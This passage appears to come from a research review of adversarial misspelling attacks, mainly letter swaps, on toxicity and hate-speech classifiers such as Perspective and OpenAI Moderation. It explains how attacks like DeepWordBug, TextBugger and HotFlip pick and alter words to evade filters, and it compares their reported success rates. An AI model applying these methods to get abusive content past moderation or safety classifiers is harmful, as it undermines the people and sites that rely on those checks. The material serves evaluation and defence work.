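Suppose the attacker can make only one swap in those five words, and each different input has an independent 10% chance of fooling the classifier. The word-list model can receive five different altered inputs, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With thirty for the character model, the chance is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. These figures exaggerate the advantage of more attempts because real variants of a word aren't independent. Each attempt should also be more likely to succeed against the word-list model, because the unknown token removes the whole word. The calculation can't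 show which effect is larger, but in the paper's experiments on movie reviews, character and word-piece models were more vulnerable than word-list ones.

The argument applies only if the attacker can find out which variants work, either by sending many messages and observing the results or by testing variants on a copy of the model. The extra choices are of little use to someone who gets a single attempt or who misspells a word by accident.

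Models that split text into smaller units often handle random errors better. *KOMBO* (2026), a study of Korean, tested models on text with random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, at error rates from 0% to 40%. Models that used word pieces were highly vulnerable, while those that used characters or the letters within them got worse only gradually as the error rate rose.

The English results in *TokSuite* are less clear. All fourteen models had about a billion parameters, not counting their token vectors, and were trained on about 100 billion tokens each. On questions with typing errors such as "doctro", they lost an average of 15% of their original accuracy. The loss was 17% for the model with ByT5's byte tokenizer, 8% with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, and 24% with GPT-4o's. The English test was based on only 40 basic questions, so a few answers could change the order. Still, the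 Llama tokenizer split "doctro" into more pieces than GPT-4o's did and its model lost less accuracy, so the number of pieces in a misspelt word isn't enough to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

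## How the words to change are chosen and success is counted

Swapping letters in random words rarely fools a classifier, but an attacker who first finds the words the score depends on may need only a few edits. Published figures differ largely because some researchers edit random words and others select them this way.

For their benchmark, Eger and Benz picked 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and, in one version, shuffled their inner letters, without checking how the model responded. This measures how well a model works on messy text. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, compared random with chosen edits on classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. Random edits to 10% of the words changed the label of only 0.5% to 2.7% of the texts. When a program with full access to the models chose both the words and the edits, it altered 4.2% to 10.8% of the words and changed 80.2%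 to 95.2% of the labels.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) divides an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. A character swap is only a transformation, so an attacker can combine it with any of the search methods below.

### Scoring each word

An attacker who sees only a classifier's outputs usually scores each word by how much the output changes when the word is removed or hidden, then misspells the words with the highest scores. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known version of this method, DeepWordBug.

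The invented classifier from the previous section, which gave "you are stupid" an 82% probability of being an insult, shows how the scoring works.

| Text as the classifier receives it | Probability of an insult |
|---|---|
| you, are, stupid | 82% |
| [unknown], are, stupid | 77% |
| you, [unknown], stupid | 85% |
| you, are, [unknown] | 21% |

An attacker needs three extra queries, and no access to the classifier's weights, to identify "stupid" as the word to misspell. Gao and colleagues call the score used to choose the word the replace-1 score.

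The other scores suit models that read a text from left to right. Take the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". Its temporal head score is the model's output for "This is definitely my favorite" minus its output for "This is definitely my". The head score ignores everything after the word, so the temporal tail score uses the end of the sentence instead. It is the output for "favorite restaurant" minus the output for "restaurant". A combined score adds the two, with a constant that sets the weight of the tail score.

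DeepWordBug then takes the words in ranked order and changes each one by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting a letter. It stops when it reaches a fixed limit on edits. The swaps can involve a word's first or last letter.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets: news stories, encyclopedia entries, questions, emails and four sets of reviews. The table gives the accuracy of a word-level model on four of these datasets, with a budget of 30 substitutions.

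| Texts | Average length in words | Unaltered | Random words | Words chosen by tail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 41 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 21.3% |
| Amazon reviews (good or bad) | 83 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 42.6% |
| Yelp reviews (good or bad) | 130 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 34.5% |
| Emails (spam or not) | 190 | 96.4% | 67.8% | 25.8% |

Choosing which words to change clearly matters, but the results in the random column are odd. Thirty edits can reach about three quarters of the words in an average news story, yet random edits lowered the model's score by barely one percentage point. They did much more harm on the emails, although they reached only about 16% of the words.

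The result for the emails probably arose because the model had learned to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam, since about 70% of the unknown tokens in that collection occurred in spam. As Gao and colleagues note, misspellings therefore work better at getting ordinary mail marked as spam than at getting spam through. Accuracy counts both kinds of error, although a spammer has no use for getting ordinary mail marked as spam.

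In a test that used only swaps, a similar model's accuracy on news stories fell from 88.45% to 14.77%. Substitutions reduced it to 12.28%. Both are well below the 25% expected from guessing among four categories, because the attack pushes the model away from the right answer. The two edits have similar effects because a word-level model usually turns either misspelling into the same unknown token. Enlarging the model's vocabulary from 5,000 words to 20,000 made little difference.

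Gao and colleagues limit the attack by Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap as two edits and a substitution as one. A limit of 30 edits therefore allows 15 swaps or 30 substitutions. Swaps look weaker in their comparison at equal limits because fewer of them are allowed, so the result doesn't show that the model recognises a swapped word more easily.

They also attacked a character-level model, which lost an average of 49% of its original accuracy when they chose the characters by replace-1 score and 11% when they chose them at random. The edits replaced single characters, so the test doesn't show how swaps affect such a model.

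### Trying several edits on each word

TextBugger chooses the edit as well as the word. When only the classifier's outputs are available, it first submits each sentence separately and discards those that the classifier labels differently from the whole text. It scores each word in the remaining sentences by how much deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label. It then makes up to five versions of the highest-scoring word by inserting a space, deleting an inner letter, swapping two inner letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike or one from a neighbouring key, or substituting a word of similar meaning. It keeps the version that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word, stopping when the label changes or the text differs too much from the original.

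Li and colleagues compared it with DeepWordBug on five toxicity detectors. DeepWordBug altered 10% of the words each time.

| Detector | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words altered by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM classifier | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Facebook fastText | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
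| Aylien | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

The success rates in the table are for a mix of edits, and Li and colleagues didn't run the program with swaps alone. It chose look-alike or neighbouring-key substitutions most often on all five detectors. DeepWordBug picked its edits without comparing them, so the table mostly shows how much it helps to try several edits on each word.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* goes further and searches every permitted edit.

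### Using the model's own gradients

An attacker with a copy of the model can avoid most of this trial and error. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) uses the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each part of the input would increase the model's error. A "flip" here is a substitution, although the abstract describes it as swapping one token for another.

If *g*(*j*, *b*) is the gradient at position *j* for letter *b*, the estimated effect of replacing the letter *a* with *b* there is *g*(*j*, *b*) − *g*(*j*, *a*). One forward and one backward pass through the model give all these values. Testing every substitution separately in a 200-character text, with a 70-character alphabet, would take about 14,000 runs. HotFlip also uses beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of edits at each step instead of only the best one.

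Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test swaps, but they treat an insertion or deletion as a series of substitutions, and a swap can be treated the same way. The estimated effect of swapping *a* at position *j* with *b* at position *j* + 1 is *g*(*j*, *b*) − *g*(*j*, *a*) + *g*(*j* + 1, *a*) − *g*(*j* + 1, *b*).

On news stories, HotFlip fooled a character-level classifier more than 90% of the time, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. When the required confidence was 50%, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters.

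Gao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about gradients. On all eight collections, ranking words by the size of the gradient did less damage to their word-level model than ranking them by any of their four scores. But their comparison used the gradient only to pick words, whereas HotFlip also uses it to pick the replacement letter and recalculates it after each edit. A gradient also describes the effect of small changes, and turning a known word into an unknown token is a large change.

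In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network, DistFlip, to imitate HotFlip. They built their own toxicity classifier, ran HotFlip on toxic comments from its training data and recorded every substitution. DistFlip learned from these records to predict which character to replace and with what. Its best version needed an average of 5.05 substitutions to change the classifier's decision, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten and 56 for random choices. When the researchers excluded the roughly 15% of comments that consisted mostly of repeated swearing, the averages fell to 1.88 for DistFlip and 24.57 for random choices. DistFlip ran 19 to 39 times as fast as the versions of HotFlip that performed about as well.

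DistFlip can also attack a classifier it has never queried. Gil and colleagues altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier scored them below 0.5, then sent them to Perspective. The average Perspective score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic". The researchers counted any score of 0.7 or below as a success, including "uncertain" results, so a site with a lower threshold would have missed fewer of these comments.

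### Fixed rules for every text

The searches described so far, apart from a trained DistFlip, start over with every text. Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, looked for a list of instructions that would work on any text. For example, an instruction to swap "o" and "c" wherever the pair appears turns "rock" into "rcok". Other instructions delete the second letter of a given pair or insert a new letter after the pair. The program goes through the list in order and stops after five edits.

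The researchers used an evolutionary search to find good lists. They assembled instructions into lists at random, tested the lists on film reviews, replaced the instructions that did worst and repeated this for 100 generations. The best list made the model misclassify 38.67% of reviews, compared with 9.29% for the best list from a random search. With a second model, the misclassification rate was just over 20%.

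Swaps contributed only part of this. Lists with one type of edit fooled the model at most 3% of the time, mainly because many instructions matched no letters. Even the longest mixed lists, with 30 instructions, left 6% of reviews unchanged.

The paper describes the rules as using no information about the model. That is true when someone applies a finished list, but the search for the list relied on the model's answers to thousands of altered reviews. The paper also seems to use the same reviews to choose the best list and to measure its success, which would overstate how well the list works on new text.

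### What counts as a success

The attack success rate depends on which texts are counted in the denominator. Suppose a toxicity classifier catches 900 of 1,000 abusive comments. After an attacker alters all 1,000, it still catches 450 of those 900 and none of the other 100. The attack caused 450 new misses, which is 50% of the comments the classifier originally caught but 45% of all the comments.

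| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Fall in accuracy | 90% − 45% | 45 percentage points |
| Fall relative to original accuracy | 45 / 90 | 50% |
| Success rate among comments caught before | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Share of all the comments now missed | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |

If the test also included 1,000 unaltered harmless comments and the filter classified 950 of them correctly, its accuracy under attack would rise to 70%, but it would be no better at stopping abuse. The most informative measure for a filter is usually the attack's success rate on abusive texts that the filter caught before they were altered.

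Gao and colleagues report relative falls in accuracy. On news stories, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, which is a drop of 69 percentage points but a relative fall of 76%. Their average fall of 68% for word-level models is also relative.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. In a medical trial, nobody would compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. For attacks on language models, a person or a program also has to judge whether each answer counts as a success. The success rate depends on the choice of judge and test prompts.

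The number of edits matters because an attack that alters every word is less useful than one that alters two. Researchers count edited words, edited characters or edit distance, so swapping two letters in a word could count as one edited word, two edited characters or an edit distance of two. The number of queries also matters because an attack that needs too many is impractical against a service that limits use.

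To count as a success, an attack must also preserve the text's meaning. TextBugger uses a model that turns sentences into vectors to compare each altered text with the original, and rejects those with a similarity below 0.8. Such a model may represent a swapped word wrongly, so human readers are a better check. In the TextBugger study by Li and colleagues, raters correctly labeled 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. They noticed 30% of the added errors and 38% of those already in the texts. In the HotFlip study, raters' accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Gil and colleagues found that raters called 89.8% of toxic comments toxic before similar edits and 87.6% after.

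Gao and colleagues relied on reading experiments by Rayner and colleagues to argue that people would understand their altered texts. But Rayner's group only transposed letters, and in fewer than half of the words. In one email, DeepWordBug changed "the east texas gas system to the carthage" to "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage". Some of the accuracy lost at a budget of 30 edits probably comes from texts that people would also struggle to read.

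### What repeated tries do to a rate

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 100, that is about 0.87. Two researchers could therefore correctly report 2% and 87% for the same attack on the same filter if one measured success per attempt and the other measured success within 100 attempts.

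Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define success at *N* tries as the share of test requests for which at least one of *N* tries works. They point out that the chance of success differs between requests, so the average success rate for a single try is a poor guide to the success rate over many tries. In each row below, a single try succeeds 2% of the time on average.

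| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every text | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 3.9% for half the texts, 0.1% for the rest | 2% | 17% | 54% |
| 20% for one text in ten, none for the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |

Putting the average chance of success into the formula overstates the result whenever the chances differ between texts, because the extra tries go mostly to texts that are hard to disguise. These differences can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on a language model succeeded less often than another with one try but more often with fifteen. To predict success at 1,000 tries, they fitted a curve to the chances of success for individual requests, using 100 tries for each. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

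Repeated tries against most classifiers also aren't independent, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time. Each new try therefore has to use a new misspelling. Even that doesn't help against a word-list model that turns all six internal swaps of "beautiful" into the same unknown token, since all six get the same score. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied this randomness, the average success rate of a single try changed little except at the highest settings, but the chances for individual prompts became much more varied.

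Limits on queries restrict both repeated guessing and the two-step search. If each independent try has a 2% chance of success, an attacker needs 35 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and a site that suspends an account after three blocked messages reduces that chance to about 6%. The average comment in TextBugger's toxicity data had 55 words, so scoring every word takes about 55 queries before the attacker changes anything. TextBugger then needs up to five more queries for each word it edits.

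The search also needs a numerical score, which Perspective provides. An ordinary comment form shows only whether a comment was blocked. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough to block it, removing one at a time doesn't change the decision, so the attacker can't tell which words matter.

An attacker can avoid these limits by reusing a misspelling that has already worked, since Hosseini and colleagues (2017) found that edits transfer between phrases. The attacker can also prepare the text on another model. Li and colleagues sent Perspective the comments that had fooled three classifiers of their own, and between 23.1% and 38.1% of them fooled Perspective too. The success rate was 60.1% when TextBugger could query Perspective directly.

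## Measured effects on toxicity classifiers

The best-known test of a character swap on a toxicity classifier used Perspective, a service run by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Perspective scores comments from 0% to 100% for toxicity. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues typed "It's stupid and wrong" into its demonstration page and got a score of 89%. Swapping two letters to make "It's stuipd and wrong" lowered the score to 17%. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%, so the model seems to have responded mainly to the word "stupid" and hardly at all to the negation.

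This test provides very little evidence about character swaps. The researchers took nine sample phrases from the Perspective website, altered them by hand and recorded the toxicity scores on 24 February 2017. Only one of the nine alterations was a character swap. The others repeated letters ("idiiot"), put full stops inside words ("mo.ron") or put spaces between letters. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. The test design lets the attacker keep trying alterations until one works, so nine successes out of nine can't be treated as a success rate.

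Hosseini and colleagues found that a misspelling that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so they suggest that an attacker could build a dictionary of such misspellings. They describe Perspective as "somewhat robust" to random changes in the toxic words but give no figures. Most misspelt or random words scored 34%, well below an insult but above the phrase with "stuipd".

These results are for the 2017 model, which Jigsaw later replaced, eventually with a character-level model. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) retested some of the old examples in 2022. The score for the phrase containing "idiiot" had risen from 20% to 88%, and the score for the one containing "mo.ron" from 13% to 86%. The score for a phrase from another study, with one letter of a swear word replaced, rose less, from 7% to 55%. The published comparison includes no example with two letters swapped, so it doesn't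 show how the newer model scored "stuipd".

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service, which leaves little time to test it. Jigsaw says that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and that it won't directly help sites move to another one.

### Tests of swaps alone

Two larger studies report swaps separately from other edits. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short sentences written to find out which kinds of hate speech a classifier misses, and 133 of them contain a swap, as in "I haet [group]". Five people checked the label of every sentence. Each classifier received the same sentences, so the misspellings were not chosen to work best against it.

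The researchers tested two BERT-based classifiers that differed only in the tweets they were trained on. They also tested two commercial filters, Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021. For Perspective, they used the identity attack score with a threshold of 50%.

| Classifier | Plain hate caught | Hate with a swap caught | Hate with a missing letter caught | Neutral sentences wrongly flagged |
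|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on 25,000 tweets | 88.6% | 69.9% | 59.3% | 79.4% |
| BERT, trained on 100,000 tweets | 90.7% | 58.6% | 47.9% | 41.3% |
| Perspective | 98.6% | 88.7% | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| SiftNinja | 7.9% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

"Plain hate" means sentences such as "I hate [group]". Swaps reduced the first three classifiers' detection rates by 10 to 32 percentage points. The other spelling changes tested all reduced these rates more: missing letters, missing spaces between words, added spaces between letters, and digits in place of letters. SiftNinja missed nearly everything even without swaps, so swaps could hardly lower its rate.

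The last column shows that the BERT classifier trained on fewer tweets flagged 79.4% of neutral sentences such as "We are a group of [group]". So it may have flagged many of the swapped sentences because they mentioned a group, without recognising "haet". Perspective flagged far fewer neutral sentences, but it flagged 46% of friendly ones such as "I love [group]", so the rest of the sentence may also explain part of its good result on swaps.

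Röttger and colleagues made most of their sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups, so the 133 swapped sentences probably come from only 19 templates, which makes the test smaller than it looks. The swapped and plain sentences also aren't matched pairs, so the differences between the columns are approximate.

Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, tested more text and more recent services. They altered comments from the widely used Jigsaw collection in nine ways, including character swaps such as "idito" for "idiot", with 1,294 test comments for each. They ran the same altered comments through nine existing detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation service.

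The accuracy figures for unaltered text in the next table are calculated from the average drops in accuracy that Kang and colleagues report. Their lowest scores are close to 50%, which suggests that about half of the comments are toxic and that a detector could score 50% by labeling every comment non-toxic. The last column gives the smallest share of toxic comments that a detector could have caught given its accuracy on swapped text, assuming that half of the comments are toxic.

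| Detector | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, swaps | Toxic comments caught with swaps, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 87% | 70.5% | 41% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84% | 61.1% | 22% |
| Detoxify, original version (best open model on swaps) | 89% | 61.9% | 24% |
| ToxicRoBERTa (worst open model on swaps) | 83% | 51.2% | 2% |

A detector reaches these minimums only if it flags no harmless comments. A detector that wrongly flags some must catch more of the toxic ones to get the same accuracy. With an accuracy of 61%, OpenAI's service could still have missed more than three quarters of the toxic comments.

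The nine detectors averaged 58% accuracy on swaps. Their average on the other five kinds of character edit ranged from 56% for repeated letters to 61% for inserted symbols. Accuracy varied more by detector than by kind of edit. On swaps alone, Perspective and ToxicRoBERTa differed by 19 points.

After a character swap, a word's letters still contain enough information to detect an insult. Kang and colleagues trained a detector on altered comments, with a language model's guesses at the meaning as extra input, and it reached 85.2% on swaps.

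The example printed in each study moves the last letter of the word, giving "haet" for "hate" and "idito" for "idiot". People find such swaps harder to read than internal ones, so *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), an earlier study of attacks on hate-speech filters, kept the first and last letters in place, although the two letters it swapped weren't always adjacent. A test that includes swaps people also struggle to read somewhat overstates what an attacker gains.

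### Attacks that mix swaps with other edits

The highest success rates come from programs that can choose among several kinds of edit. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) built one such program, ToxicTrap, to attack classifiers based on BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used it only on toxic texts that the classifier had correctly flagged.

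Like DeepWordBug, ToxicTrap ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score and alters the highest-ranked ones first. The recommended version can swap adjacent letters, insert or delete a letter, substitute a look-alike character, or replace the whole word with one of its twenty nearest neighbours in a list of related words. Bespalov and colleagues also ran it with word replacement alone.

| Classifier | Success, word replacement only | Success, with character edits too | Words altered, with character edits |
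|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 96.8% | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Wikipedia comments, six labels | 95.9% | 98.8% | 7.0% |
| Tweets, three classes | 66.7% | 72.2% | 19.4% |

There is no figure for swaps alone or for character edits alone, so the 99% isn't evidence about swaps. Adding all the character edits to word replacement raised the success rate by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Word replacement had already fooled the two comment classifiers more than 95% of the time, leaving little room for improvement, so the small gain doesn't mean the character edits are weak.

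Word replacement can also remove the toxicity itself, which misspelling avoids. In one of the printed examples, ToxicTrap changed "some shitty arena tour" to "some lousy arena tour", and the classifier labeled the result harmless. Many people would agree with that label. Misspelling the word as "shtity" would have kept the swear word in the tweet.

For tweets, using a beam search raised the success rate from 72.2% to 90.1%, but it also raised the average number of queries from 48 to 442.

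After Bespalov and colleagues further trained the tweet classifier on successful ToxicTrap attacks, ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72.2% to 11.2%, and the classifier did about as well as before on ordinary tweets. A version trained on examples from five other attacks reduced the rate to 6.1%, but its recall on ordinary tweets, averaged over the three classes, fell from 71% to 64%. Since these attacks also mix several kinds of edit, the improvement may not apply equally to swaps.

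Some recent headline figures come from attacks that don't involve misspelling. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) reports that a BERT classifier's accuracy was 0.06% under a white-box attack that replaces whole words. The attack worked on 5,026 of 7,400 comments (67.9%), and the 0.06% seems to cover only those. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, so at least 4,443 of the successes must have made a harmless comment look toxic instead of letting abuse through.

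### Misspellings that people write

Le, Lee and colleagues, in *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had typed, drawn from 18 million sentences, many of them from hateful or abusive posts. Their program, ANTHRO, finds variants of a word by sound. It keeps the beginning of the word, drops the later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits that stand for groups of similar sounds, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. It also recognises look-alikes such as "0" for "o".

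ANTHRO then checks the edit distance to avoid picking up unrelated words. In their attacks on classifiers, Le and colleagues allowed a Levenshtein distance of one, and a swap has a distance of two. "Stuipd" has the same sound code as "stupid" because the swap keeps the consonants in order, but the distance rule removes it. Their results for human misspellings therefore exclude swaps.

Le and colleagues also checked how many machine-made misspellings appear online. TextBugger's rules, which include swaps, produced 244 variants of five strong swear words. Of these, 126 (52%) had each been written by at least 50 different Reddit users. Of about 152,000 variants of more than 3,000 offensive words, only 7% appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. Both percentages cover all of TextBugger's edits together. None of 31 DeepWordBug variants met the 50-user threshold on Reddit, but Le and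 colleagues used a version that relies on look-alike characters, so that result isn't about swaps.

People may misspell offensive words often even when the percentage is low, because a program can generate dozens of variants of a word, while people may use three of them constantly and ignore the rest.

Le and colleagues then showed people pairs of altered texts, one by ANTHRO and one by TextBugger, and asked which was more likely written by a human. Both online workers and professional annotators chose the ANTHRO text about 70% of the time. Their reasons included that "stuupid" looked like a genuine typing error while "sutpid" didn't, and that a search of Reddit found "kiills" more often than "klils". This suggests that at least some swaps look odd to people who spend time online. The researchers also say that "gabrage" distorts the meaning of "garbage", which is harder to accept because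 people easily read internal swaps in the experiments described earlier.

NoisyHate is a test set of toxic comments containing misspellings that people had used on social media. To build it, Ye and colleagues took comments from the Jigsaw collection, used a BERT classifier to find the most important word in each, and replaced that word with one of its misspellings. Online workers then rejected the unconvincing replacements, which left 1,339 comments.

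Ye and colleagues sort the misspellings into five types: repeated letters, missing letters, special characters, mixed capitals, and capitals that spell out a second word. None of these is a swap, but that is weak evidence that people don't use them, because the set's misspellings come from ANTHRO, which is poorly suited to finding swaps. The researchers also deliberately picked more of the rarer types to make the set varied, so its proportions don't reflect how people write.

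Neither collection therefore gives a count of swaps in real abuse. They show that people use many other methods, and that repeated letters were common enough to dominate the search results before Ye and colleagues adjusted the sampling. Repeating a letter can add emphasis as well as disguise the word.

### Do classifiers cope better with human misspellings?

Human-written misspellings work about as well as machine-generated ones when the attacker can test different misspellings and keep the best. Le and colleagues attacked classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and online bullying, and counted only texts that each classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

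| Classifier | Success with human misspellings (no swaps) | Success with TextBugger (mixed edits) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71% to 82% | 76% to 94% |
| RoBERTa | 78% to 93% | 72% to 87% |

The human misspellings were more effective than TextBugger against RoBERTa but less effective against BERT. RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, distinguishes capital letters from lowercase ones, while the BERT model in this test does not. People often change capitalization when they alter a word, as in "democRATs", which can fool RoBERTa but not this BERT model.

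Random use of the same misspellings does far less. Le and colleagues altered 200 toxic comments and sent them to Perspective. It caught 95% of the originals, 90% after they had replaced a quarter of the words at random with human misspellings, and 82% after they had replaced half. When they selected the words and chose the most effective edits from both ANTHRO and TextBugger, it caught only 12%. (They call these figures precision, but with only toxic comments in the test, the figures must mean the share caught.)

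NoisyHate falls between the two, because it alters an important word but chooses the misspelling at random. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the altered ones. A BERT classifier caught 55.7% of the altered ones. Perspective's 14-point drop is substantial for a single misspelling that nobody had tuned to it.

Kang and colleagues describe NoisyHate as milder than their own machine-made edits, and the detector they trained did better on it. The existing services' scores on the two tests, such as Perspective's 67.2% on NoisyHate and 70.5% on Kang's swaps, can't be compared directly because NoisyHate contains only toxic comments. A filter that passed everything would score 0% on NoisyHate and about 50% on Kang's test. The two groups may also have used different versions of Perspective.

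In these studies, the effect of a misspelling depends more on where the attacker puts it, and whether the attacker can choose the one that works best, than on whether a person or a program invented it. This should also apply to swaps, but none of the studies compared random swaps with chosen ones on the same toxicity classifier.

### Other languages and services

Evidence from other languages is thinner, and it doesn't isolate swaps. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) groups the ways of disguising Korean insults into five categories and tests a classifier trained on examples of them. The classifier got 27% of texts wrong when the changes kept the pronunciation, 29% when they used look-alike symbols or another script, 35% when they altered spacing and syllables (the category closest to a swap), and 36% when they added symbols and emojis. The researchers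 think changes to spacing and syllables do more damage because they disrupt token boundaries.

Character swaps also differ between writing systems. Korean combines letters into syllable blocks, so an attacker can swap letters or whole blocks. A Mandarin character usually stands for a whole syllable and contains no letters to swap. For this reason, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests by Röttger and colleagues to ten languages, has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

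Most research on commercial services covers Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation service. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial services, notes that the others have received little attention. Perspective is closing, so much of the published evidence on swaps will soon describe a product that sites can no longer use.

### The results side by side

The table includes two results from the previous section, TextBugger's and DistFlip's attacks on Perspective. "Fixed" means every classifier received the same altered texts. "Caught" is the share of toxic or hateful texts that the classifier flagged, and "success" is the share of attacked texts that got past it. Accuracy is the share of all texts, including harmless ones, that the classifier labeled correctly.

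| Study | Target | Edits | Random or chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Perspective, 2017 | One swap | Chosen by hand | Score fell from 89% to 17% |
| Röttger and colleagues | Perspective, 2020 | Swaps only | Fixed | 88.7% caught (plain hate: 98.6%) |
| Röttger and colleagues | Two BERT classifiers | Swaps only | Fixed | 69.9% and 58.6% caught (plain hate: 88.6% and 90.7%) |
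| Kang and colleagues | Perspective | Swaps only | Fixed | 70.5% accuracy (unaltered: about 87%) |
| Kang and colleagues | OpenAI Moderation | Swaps only | Fixed | 61.1% accuracy (unaltered: about 84%) |
| Li and colleagues (TextBugger) | Perspective | Mixed, including swaps | Chosen by querying the target | 60.1% success |
| Gil and colleagues (DistFlip) | Perspective | Substitutions only | Chosen on another classifier | 42% success |
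| Bespalov and colleagues | BERT and DistilBERT classifiers | Mixed, including swaps and word replacement | Chosen by querying the target | 72.2% to 99.3% success |
| Le and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa classifiers | Human misspellings, no swaps | Chosen by querying the target | 71% to 93% success |
| Le and colleagues | Perspective | Human misspellings, no swaps | Random, half the words | 82% caught (unaltered: 95%) |
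| Le and colleagues | Perspective | Human misspellings and TextBugger's edits | Chosen | 12% caught (unaltered: 95%) |
| Ye and colleagues | Perspective | Human misspellings, no swaps | Important word, random misspelling | 67.2% caught (unaltered: 81.4%) |
| *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* | Classifier trained on disguised Korean text | Mixed changes to spacing and syllables | Fixed | 35% of texts misclassified |

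## Scrambled words in large language models, guard models and refusals

Swapping letters in a request to a chatbot helps an attacker only if the model can still read the request, and large models read damaged text very well. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues asked language models to restore scrambled sentences and answer questions about scrambled passages. They concluded that GPT-4 could handle such text almost perfectly.

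### How much damage a model can read

In the maths tests described earlier, Zhuo and colleagues gave models correctly spelt problems with every character as a separate token. A fairly large model lost little accuracy, while a very small one lost more than half. A February 2026 version of the study, retitled *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, also reports results for text with its letters out of order.

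Their program picked 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words with more than two letters and shuffled all the letters in each, including the first and last. It left numerals unchanged. One problem begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi", which stands for "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber". In a separate test, each chosen word received a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion, which could turn "world" into "w0adl".

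| Model | Unaltered | 30% of words shuffled | All words shuffled | Four edits in 30% of words | Four edits in all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 69.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 85.7% | 71.6% | 50.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 83.0% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 79.8% | 35.8% | 62.5% | 6.9% |
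| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 67.0% | 14.0% | 45.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 26.5% | 0.8% | 17.2% | 0.6% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell by only four percentage points when every word was scrambled, although few people could read the scrambled text. Qwen3-8B is almost as accurate as DeepSeek-Reasoner on clean text but solved only one in seven of the scrambled problems.

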